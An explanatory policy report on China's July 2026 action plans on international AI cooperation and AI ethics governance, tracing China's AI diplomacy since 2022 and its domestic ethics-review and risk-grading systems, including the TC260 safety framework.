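# China's July 2026 Action Plans on International AI Cooperation and AI Ethics Governance

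## What China released on 17 July 2026

The Chinese government released two policy documents on artificial intelligence (AI) on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. One covers international cooperation in developing and using AI, and the other covers AI ethics and the control of AI risks. The documents are separate, and different ministries led the work on each, although news reports often treat them as one.

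The first is the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development (人工智能合作发展行动计划), or the cooperation plan. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued it with other government departments not named in the official announcement. In *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》发布*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, 魏 and 杨 (2026) wrote that the plan was meant to carry out President Xi Jinping's instruction that AI should be an international public good for all humanity. They also described it as a response to United Nations appeals for closer cooperation on AI and a narrower digital divide, the gap between those who have digital technology and those who lack it.

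The second is the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan (国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划), or the ethics plan. The lead agency was the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates Chinese industry and telecoms. According to *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (周 and 杨, 2026), the plan is meant to give other countries a framework for action on AI ethics that combines principles with practical steps.

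The Chinese wording for the release of the two plans differs slightly. The NDRC "released" the cooperation plan with relevant "departments" (部门), meaning parts of the government. The MIIT "guided the release" of the ethics plan with relevant "parties" (方面), a looser word that could also cover companies, research institutes or industry associations. It is therefore unclear who wrote the ethics plan, which may carry slightly less state authority than the cooperation plan.

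Press reports merged the two plans, partly because news of them came out almost together. Xinhua published its Chinese stories on them within an hour of each other, and the government's English website posted the English versions three minutes apart. HKCNA's *《人工智能合作發展行動計劃》發布 提出八項行動* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency report, names only the cooperation plan in its headline, then turns to the ethics plan and, a sentence later, calls it simply "the action plan". A hurried reader would think that the NDRC had issued rules on risk grading. The English titles also vary. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) uses that name for the cooperation plan. China had also published a similarly named document, the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 plan), at the same conference a year earlier.

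CGAIG's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) lists a different issuer and different contents for each of the two plans. CGAIG is a governance research center at Fudan University in Shanghai, and the article is its translation of a report from a Chinese posts-and-telecoms newspaper.

### The two plans side by side

| | Cooperation plan | Ethics plan |
|---|---|---|
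| Lead agency | NDRC, with other government departments | MIIT, with "relevant parties" |
| Main concern | Sharing the means to build and use AI | Controlling the ethical risks of AI |
| Contents | Eight actions: data supply; access to computing power; open-source sharing; use of AI across industries; training of talent; rules and standards; cooperation on safety and security; AI for good | Five directions: ethics governance across the AI lifecycle; risk classification and grading; agile governance; cooperation along industrial chains; a favorable social environment |
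| UN texts cited | The 2030 Sustainable Development Goals | The Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact |

The cooperation plan has eight paragraphs, none longer than four sentences, in the full text reprinted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划*, 2026). The first five concern what an AI industry needs or does, such as data and skilled people. The last three concern rules, safety and ethics, where the two plans overlap. Under the eighth action, for instance, the NDRC and its partners propose a common system of AI ethics norms and want to remove algorithmic bias. In the ethics plan, the MIIT also lists bias correction among the technologies it wants developers to share.

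Most sentences in the Chinese text of the cooperation plan don't specify who is supposed to act. They begin with verbs ("promote", "jointly build", "support") and have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese official prose. English accounts have to supply a subject, and they choose different ones. LexisNexis' legal database notice, *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), uses "China will deepen cooperation", which sounds like a commitment. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) renders the line on open-source communities as encouragement to "countries" in general. Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) uses "efforts will be made", which leaves the actor unspecified. Most lines in the plan could refer to either China or countries in general, but some point to China, most clearly the one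 on providing affordable computing services to developing countries.

There is less doubt about the ethics plan. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes it as a call on countries to act "in light of their national conditions", so each government decides what to do and how far to go. According to Xinhua, the MIIT's own follow-up consists of working with international organizations, running cooperation programs on ethics governance for developing countries and bringing technology ethics into Chinese schooling.

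That day the NDRC also released a collection of ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with foreign partners. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) notes that this was the third such collection in three years. The collection is publicity material and is not part of either plan.

### The agencies and the conference

The NDRC's involvement suggests that Beijing sees AI cooperation partly as economic policy. The commission steers economic development and coordinates "AI+", the national policy of spreading AI throughout the economy. Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* covers that domestic role. The NDRC was already talking about exporting the approach in August 2025. CCTV+'s *China pledges to promote global cooperation on AI development* (2025) records a press conference at which Zhang Kailin, a deputy director in its high-tech department,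 promised to "share adaptive technology solutions with other countries" and to make open-source AI easier to use. The third action of the cooperation plan, released eleven months later, contains much the same promise.

The MIIT deals with manufacturers, software companies and telecoms operators. That probably explains why a document about ethics includes a direction on industrial chains, the firms from chip and data suppliers to the company that sells the finished product. The ministry wants these firms to settle which of them is responsible for what.

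Two other agencies matter to China's international AI policy, though the announcements of 17 July name neither. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles the diplomacy and published the official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and online content, and its website carried an earlier statement of China's position, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Either agency could be among the unnamed departments and parties behind the July plans.

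WAIC is partly a trade fair and partly a diplomatic occasion. The 2026 edition ran from 17 to 20 July (Chen, 2026, *AI for good, co-creating the future*), and the government now pairs the event with a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200 robotics firms on the exhibition floor and Xi's first keynote in the event's nine-year history. The day before the opening, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The cooperation plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

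### What an "action plan" is in Chinese policy

In Chinese government, an action plan is an administrative document. The leadership of the Communist Party and the State Council, the country's executive, set a direction, a ministry turns it into a list of tasks, and officials below the ministry carry them out. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a domestic action plan for linking up the country's computing facilities, follows this pattern. It opens by citing decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, which it is meant to implement, and two government documents from 2023 that assigned the tasks. It calls for a fairly complete set of standards and rules by 2026 and standardized links between public computing facilities nationwide by 2028. A blog commentary, *Integration and Empowerment of Industrial Internet and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), similarly treats an MIIT action plan from January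 2026 as one more step toward goals that a Party plenum had already set.

Officials sometimes work out the details in a later document. *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives a recent example. The Chinese authorities opened a draft implementation plan for a week of public comment in April 2026 and released the final version on 8 June.

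Neither action plan is a law, because neither went through the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, which pass China's statutes. A company can ignore the plans without breaking any rule, unless a ministry later writes the same demands into a binding regulation. The plans are also not treaties, since no other state has signed or ratified them. The WAICO agreement differs because governments signed it.

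Inside China such plans still carry weight, because officials answer to their superiors and ministries control money and permits. But superiors need something to check officials against, and the cooperation plan offers very little. It has no deadlines, budget, numerical targets or penalties, and it names no department to take charge of any action. The only year in the text is 2030, which appears as part of the name of the UN's development goals. By contrast, the State Council's domestic "AI+" policy, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), sets targets for the rate of use of AI agents and new smart devices of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

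Part of the difference comes from the subject, since the NDRC cannot set deadlines for Brazil or Indonesia. But it could have said how much China itself would provide, such as the amount of computing service for developing countries, and it did not, though Xi did offer 5,000 training places over five years in his keynote. Xinhua's summaries of the ethics plan give no dates or sums either. Both documents are best read as statements of direction, and their practical value depends on what ministries do afterwards.

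### Terms that recur in the plans

*Compute* is the computing power needed to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from large numbers of specialized chips in data centers, which makes it expensive and, for many countries, hard to get. China is offering to share compute although it is short of it too, especially the most advanced kind. Practitioners at the conference told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and that Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, through partners abroad.

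An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer may keep the training data and methods secret, so an open-weight model is not necessarily fully open-source. The cooperation plan uses only the broader term "open source" (开源), which it applies to large models, basic algorithms and software tools. Downloading a model can be the most realistic starting point for a country without the compute to train a large one, so the NDRC and its partners support other countries in adapting open-source models to local needs.

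*Capacity building*, an old term from development aid, here means training, equipment and advice that help a country develop or use AI on its own. Graylin and colleagues report that a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in early July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building. Both of China's plans stress capacity building, so Beijing is offering what many governments had just asked for.

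The *AI lifecycle* covers every stage of a system's existence, from its design and training data to its deployment, use and retirement. *Lifecycle governance* means rules for all of those stages, not only for the finished product. The idea has been in Chinese policy since at least 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, the announcement of a set of ethics norms from an expert committee. The norms are meant to build ethics into the whole lifecycle. The committee divided the relevant activities into management, research and development, supply (production, operation and sales), and use. Under that scheme, a hospital that uses a diagnostic system has ethical duties separate from those of the company that built it.

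*Risk classification and grading* (分类分级) means classifying AI risks by type, such as threats to privacy or physical safety, and grading them by severity, so that graver risks face stricter controls. Xinhua translates the phrase as "categorized and tiered risk prevention and control". *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, uses "risk-based regulation", which is easier to read but loses the distinction between type and severity. *Agile governance*, the next item in the ethics plan, is the Chinese policy term for rules that regulators adjust often as the technology changes.

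The *Global Digital Compact* is an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Governments committed to closing digital divides and strengthening the international governance of AI, among other aims. Like the Chinese plans, the Compact is not legally binding. Xinhua places the ethics plan "within the framework" of the Pact and the Compact. The cooperation plan does not refer directly to either, though its language on developing countries is similar to the Compact's. Citing the Compact lets the MIIT present its proposals as a way to carry out an agreement that governments have already accepted at the UN, but it does not mean the UN has approved the proposals.

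## China's international AI proposals, 2022 to June 2026

Most of what Beijing proposed in July 2026 had appeared in earlier Chinese documents. The first, from 2022, dealt with ethics and risk control. By 2024 Chinese diplomats were prioritizing help for developing countries, and from July 2025 they also campaigned for a new international organization based in Shanghai.

### Ethics and sovereignty, 2022 and 2023

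On 16 November 2022, China submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Wang (2022) reported the submission in the China Daily article *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. The paper is mostly about civilian technology, but China may have submitted it there because it followed a Chinese paper of December 2021 on military uses of AI.

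The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) advises governments on regulation, research, use and international cooperation. It recommends that they make developers consider ethics throughout their research and avoid the premature use of technologies that could do serious harm. It also advises them to evaluate AI products before use, train their operators, and prepare emergency and compensation measures. Two phrases in the part on regulation, "agile governance" and "tiered and categorized management", reappeared almost four years later in the ethics plan. The Chinese government also wanted an international agreement on AI ethics, provided it respected each country's own practices. The paper contains little on poorer countries and no offer of aid.

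Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, the summit of China's overseas infrastructure program (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

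The Initiative repeats the ethics paper in several of its eleven points but is more political. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing asked AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other states. In the Chinese version, Beijing also asked suppliers to accept those countries' legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖).

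Beijing also said that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, most likely a reference to the limits the United States had introduced a year earlier on sales of advanced chips to China. It supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

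### Capacity building, 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States sponsored it, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. China then sponsored a second resolution, on capacity building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, saw the two as complementary, with the American text more general and the Chinese one focused on helping countries that had fallen behind.

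In the non-binding UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolved to narrow the AI divide and encouraged richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". They excluded military AI and asked the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles developing countries face. The resolution refers repeatedly to human rights, a term absent from the 2023 Initiative. China may have needed that language to win Western support.

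The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day of the vote, Fu criticized a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment.

Three days later WAIC issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*. The version that the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office published (2024) is written as a promise by "we" but lists no signatories. Its five parts cover development, safety, a governance system, public participation and social well-being. Much of this was familiar, but the material on AI's effects on jobs, care for the elderly, and public consultation on decisions about AI was newer.

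At a UN meeting in New York in September 2024, foreign minister Wang Yi announced the capacity-building plan in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024). He presented it as China's way of carrying out the July resolution, which by then had 143 co-sponsors. The blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reproduces the plan's full text, which sets out five goals and ten Chinese actions. Eight of the actions begin "China is ready to", for example to build joint laboratories, develop language data or share its methods for testing and certifying AI. In the only action with a number and a date, China promises ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

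Before making that promise, China had already held a first workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, and nearly 40 countries took part. East China Normal University hosted another session in the series in October 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) linked that session directly to the resolution and the plan.

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which in UN practice means an informal group of states with a shared interest in a topic. China and Zambia co-chaired its first meeting, and UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* says its purpose is to put the capacity-building goals and actions into practice. Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, attended the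 launch in December 2024, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Their attendance showed interest but did not commit their governments to anything. Another event in New York in May 2025 drew representatives of more than 70 countries and international organizations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025).

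### The thirteen points of the 2025 plan

The 2025 plan, published at WAIC on 26 July 2025, was China's broadest proposal up to then. The table groups its thirteen points by subject and keeps their original numbers.

| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Developing and using AI | (1) Joint efforts by governments, companies, researchers and citizens; (2) innovation, with fewer technology barriers; (3) AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and other industries; (9) early use in public services |
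| What AI needs | (4) Clean power, networks, data centers and compute; (5) open-source communities and platforms; (6) high-quality data and possibly a global platform for sharing it; (7) energy and water efficiency |
| Rules and safety | (8) Common technical standards; (10) risk assessment, testing and emergency response |
| International institutions and aid | (11) The Global Digital Compact; (12) capacity building; (13) exchanges among companies, researchers, think tanks and officials |

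The seventh point covered the electricity and water that AI consumes, which the 2023 Initiative had left out. It proposed common efficiency standards, low-power chips and more efficient algorithms. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) highlighted the efficiency standards and the proposal for a single system of compute standards. The institute had reason to notice them because whoever writes such standards can affect which equipment works together.

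The points on open source and safety are more detailed than those in earlier documents. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs combines sharing of technical documentation with safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources but does not define what counts as sensitive, so each government can presumably decide for itself. On safety, it calls for countries to share information about threats, secure training data, and find ways to trace AI services back to their source in cases of misuse.

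Under the twelfth point, the leading AI countries would help developing countries through infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. They would also build platforms for countries to recognize each other's safety assessments. That could spare a small country from repeating expensive tests, but it would have to trust the foreign laboratory that did them.

The 2023 Initiative had urged the major powers to be prudent with military AI, but the 2025 plan leaves out military uses. The plan also replaces the Initiative's complaint about coercive measures with the aim to "reduce and remove technology barriers". This milder wording made the text easier for other governments to welcome. Many of the plan's subjects, such as data, compute and open source, returned in the 2026 cooperation plan.

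### The proposal for a world AI organization

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference on the same day by proposing a world AI cooperation organization. He argued that global AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a framework of rules with broad consensus (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). Li also named dangers including deepfakes and the false statements that AI models make up.

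The speech came three days after the Trump administration published a plan to expand American AI exports to allies. Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) connects the two. Without naming the United States, Li warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and complained of a chip shortage and restrictions on the exchange of talent.

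Li had already asked for an international mechanism with universal participation at WAIC in 2024, along with closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 2025 he added a name for the organization and a provisional location in Shanghai. The 2025 plan, released the same day, does not mention the organization.

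China then took its AI proposals to a series of summits. On 1 September 2025, in Tianjin, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic group, issued a statement on AI. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives an English translation. The leaders welcomed China's capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends, and offered to use the SCO's network of banks to support AI investment. The statement lists China, Russia, Iran and Pakistan among the participating states, but not India, which is also a member.

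The leaders' wider Tianjin Declaration affirms that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, "in line with" the 2024 UN resolution. This is a generous reading of the resolution, in which the General Assembly wrote of equal *opportunities* and added respect for intellectual property. The AI passages in Geopolitechs' translation do not mention Li's proposed organization either, although the leaders took note of proposals for an AI mechanism within the SCO.

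In New York on 23 September, Li presented another proposal, the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative. It is an international version of the domestic AI+ policy, which the State Council had set out the month before. The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes five "campaigns" that countries could run according to their own conditions: public well-being, technological advancement, industrial application, culture and the training of talent. Examples range from telemedicine in remote regions to the digital preservation of cultural treasures. None of the five campaigns is about safety. In his speech, Li also promised a five-year funding program for digital capacity building in developing countries, but he gave no amount (*Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting*, 2025).

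Xi made the case for the new organization on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. These were his first comments on the proposal, according to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025). He said the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". His choice of APEC mattered because its members include the United States, Japan and other countries wary of Chinese technology. Earlier that year, China had mostly presented its AI proposals at its own conference, to its SCO partners and at a UN meeting on development.

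In June 2026 the government included AI in a broader argument about world order. The State Council's information office presented a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions* (Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). At a press conference that day, Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of the NDRC, spoke of openness and multilateralism and said China was ready to explore cooperation on AI regulation (Xinhua, *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July*, 2026). A month later the NDRC issued the cooperation plan, and the organization Li had proposed was established.

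### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI within the UN. The commitment was part of what the United Nations called the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of AI. In its 2025 plan, China supported both the panel and a second UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and asked for them to start work early.

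The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts from different regions and disciplines who assess the evidence about AI for governments under a General Assembly resolution. The Global Dialogue is a forum in which governments and others compare policies and try to align them. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, dates the Dialogue's launch to September 2025 and its first full meeting to July 2026 in Geneva, where participants discussed the panel's preliminary findings, with more detailed assessments still to come.

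When China released its two plans, the UN had one body for scientific advice on AI and another for discussion, and both had barely started work. Neither can impose rules on governments or companies, so they fall short of the international institution "to govern AI" that China had wanted the UN to discuss in 2023.

### How WAIC became a diplomatic venue

WAIC began as a tool of industrial policy. In 2017 the State Council issued a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai wanted a large share of the business. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces the conference to that plan. Shanghai held the first conference in 2018, and its 2019–2021 AI plan described WAIC as a platform for gathering innovation resources from around the world.

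The foreign guests in those years were mostly business figures. The best-known session was a 2019 debate between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. There was already some interest in governance. In his letter to the first conference, Xi asked countries to explore questions of law, security, employment and ethics together.

Diplomats took a much larger part in 2024. That year's event was also titled the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and a Foreign Ministry official helped introduce it to the press. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024) lists nine national ministries and agencies as co-hosts. The UN's industrial development agency used the event to open a manufacturing center in Shanghai and launch a global alliance on AI for industry, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees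 moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). Companies and other participants still reached agreements worth more than 40 billion yuan, about $5.5 billion, a figure that China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) reports in the same sentence as the Shanghai Declaration.

The Fudan center counted more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions at the 2025 conference, with ministerial-level officials from over 30 countries. In 2026 Xi attended in person and UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave an opening address. American participation declined. Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Musk had spoken at earlier editions, but Thome found none of the prominent Western technologists and former officials of past years at the 2026 event.

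Thome also cites the organizers' figures for the online audience, which rose from about 253 million in 2020 to more than 2 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure equals about a quarter of the world's population, so it probably measures views rather than people. Ministers' attendance is better evidence of the change.

### Ideas that recur

Chinese officials have described AI as an international public good with varying confidence. In May 2025, a side-event summary published by the United Nations (2025) said that AI "can serve as a global public good". The Chinese text of the 2025 plan similarly says that AI "can also be" (也可以是) an international public good, but the official English translation says that it is one. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance notes that the State Council adopted the description in its domestic AI+ policy that August. By July 2026, Xinhua was presenting it as the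 idea behind the cooperation plan.

In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A freely downloadable model comes fairly close to this definition, but compute does not, because chip capacity used by one person is unavailable to others and the owner can refuse access. Chinese officials use the term more loosely for anything a country offers for the common benefit. In his September 2025 speech, Li applied it to China's Global Development Initiative, a diplomatic program.

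National sovereignty is a recurring principle in the proposals from 2023 on. In the Shanghai Declaration, it includes respect for a customer country's social system, religion and values. In the SCO statement, it is a condition for cooperation on rules and standards. The principle gives small countries some protection against foreign suppliers that ignore their laws, but it also lets every government reject outside criticism of how it uses AI at home and makes strict common rules hard to agree on.

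The commitment to the UN as the main channel is harder to reconcile with China's actions. In September 2024 Wang Yi wanted an AI governance mechanism "within the U.N. framework". Ten months later Li proposed a separate organization in Shanghai, the same day China published a plan calling the UN the main channel. ANSI understood the new body as a complement to the UN's work. The two can coexist if the new body concentrates on training and technical help, but they would overlap more if it set governance rules, as Xi suggested at APEC. China had also joined the other leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in a declaration on AI governance that, in Yao's account, rejected duplication and kept the UN at the center.

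China's stated approach to AI risk is to give equal weight to development and to 安全, which means both safety and security, but safety took up less of its documents over time. The 2022 paper was almost entirely about controlling risk. In the 2025 plan, one of the thirteen points deals chiefly with safety, and in the AI+ initiative the subject gets half a sentence. Yao sees a similar shift among other governments, citing the summits in Paris and India and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes.

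China continued to recommend risk classification and grading after the shift, but in weaker language. It told governments to apply the practice in 2022 and to carry it out in 2023, but by 2025 it asked countries only to "explore" it. None of these documents defines any risk categories or severity levels, so a government wanting to follow the advice would have had to consult China's domestic rules to see what it meant in practice.

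## How China reviews AI ethics and grades AI risks at home

The ethics plan takes its vocabulary from two domestic systems. One is ethics review, in which a committee examines an AI project before work begins. The Ministry of Science and Technology created it, and the MIIT now runs it for AI. The other is risk grading, which technical experts are developing under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Ethics review is compulsory for many projects, but the grading system still consists mostly of advice and draft standards.

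### From principles to ethics committees

The principles come from the 2021 ethics norms, which set six general requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, control and reliability, accountability, and better knowledge of ethics. Under the norms, people should also be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. The norms have no review procedure or penalties, so a company could endorse them without changing its practices.

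The procedure comes from the trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments put into force on 1 December 2023. The measures cover all of science, from embryo research to algorithms. An organization working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organization.

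Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 list has seven kinds of project, four of them biomedical. The other three are:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilize the public or steer its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at stake

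### The AI ethics measures of 2026

The MIIT published draft measures specifically for AI in August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* dates the final version to 20 March 2026. It took effect that day, but the ministry didn't announce it until 3 April, so many accounts give the later date. CSET's translation of the draft refers to "ethics management services", while the final title refers to "ethics review and services". The measures are still labeled as a trial.

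Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has a full English translation of the measures. They cover research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Committees must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organization without a suitable committee can use a service center, which local governments and ministries may set up. To limit conflicts of interest, a center may not do both the first and second reviews of the same project.

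The project leader applies with a description of the algorithms, data sources and intended users, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members then meet to consider whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the system treats people fairly, and whether users can control it. They also look at transparency, privacy and records that would show who was responsible for a failure. The fairness review covers "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), a phrase often associated with delivery apps that push couriers to work faster.

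The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. The English translation calls the last option "approval after modification", but under the Chinese text, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), a Chinese Academy of Sciences newsletter, the committee must review the project again after the applicant makes the changes (修改后再审). The committee generally checks an approved project at least once every 12 months and can suspend or end it. Two members can review a project if its risks are no greater than those of everyday life. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours.

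The MIIT kept the 2023 list of three AI categories that require expert re-examination. Provincial authorities or national ministries assemble the experts, who also have 30 days, and the committee then checks the project about every six months. A project can skip the re-examination if another regulator already checks its ethics when registering or licensing it under the rules on generative AI, synthetic media or recommendation algorithms. This exception could cover many well-known chatbots.

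Geopolitechs' commentary makes the measures sound stricter than its own translation does. It says that every company developing AI must have a committee, and that companies must show proof of ethics review to file an algorithm with regulators. But the article on committees refers to the narrower 2023 requirement, and the measures contain no such filing rule.

The measures' main duties are compulsory, although Xinhua's English-language *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "guideline". The ten departments issued them as a joint notice, which cannot create penalties under Chinese law. Officials who want to punish a violation must rely on other laws, such as those on data security and personal information.

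The measures also have a chapter on helping organizations comply. According to a question-and-answer article in 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, companies lack technical tools and clear standards for ethics work, and support for smaller firms should lower their costs. In May 2026 the MIIT began a pilot program in provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). The ministry wanted to find practical ways to carry out the reviews, so the review system was still in development when the ministry released the international ethics plan two months later.

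### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, is mainly responsible for grading AI risks. It released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), the English text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, divides the risks into two groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data, leaks of personal information and false statements presented as fact. Application risks come from how people use it, such as in cyberattacks, fraud or medical diagnosis.

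Some entries reflect Chinese political concerns. The committee counted foreign export restrictions as an inherent risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. It also listed "cognitive warfare", the use of fake content and social media bots to shape what a population believes. The risk that AI might try to seize control from humans appears last, under ethical risks.

Version 1.0 matched these risks with countermeasures but had no scale for rating their severity. TC260 only recommended that China classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses. It also proposed a register of systems that pass a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity or serve particular industries.

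TC260 and the national computer emergency response center published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It added a third group, derivative risks, which are the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and water, and damage to education. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that they also include emotional dependence on human-like AI products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* wrongly attributes all three groups to version 1.0, though that version did include some of the individual concerns, including employment and loss of control.

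The new version also covers open-weight models in more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. TC260 warned that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones, and that defects in one model could spread to every product built on it. Version 1.0 had mentioned the second problem briefly. The proposed remedy is simply to assess the spread of such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. China's leading developers release many open-weight models, so stricter advice would have affected an important national industry.

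**How the grading works.** TC260 uses three criteria in version 2.0:

1. *Application scenario*: what people use the system for. A mistake in a hospital matters more than one in a video game.
2. *Level of intelligence*: roughly, how capable the system is and how much it can do without a person.
3. *Scale*: how widely people use it.

The result is one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. These translations come from *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. China's emergency law uses the Chinese names of the top four levels to grade accidents and disasters, so officials already know them.

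The accounts of the framework contain no formula for combining the criteria, so it is unclear, for example, whether a simple system with 100 million users ranks above a very capable one with a thousand. Sheehan and Singer consider the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt it.

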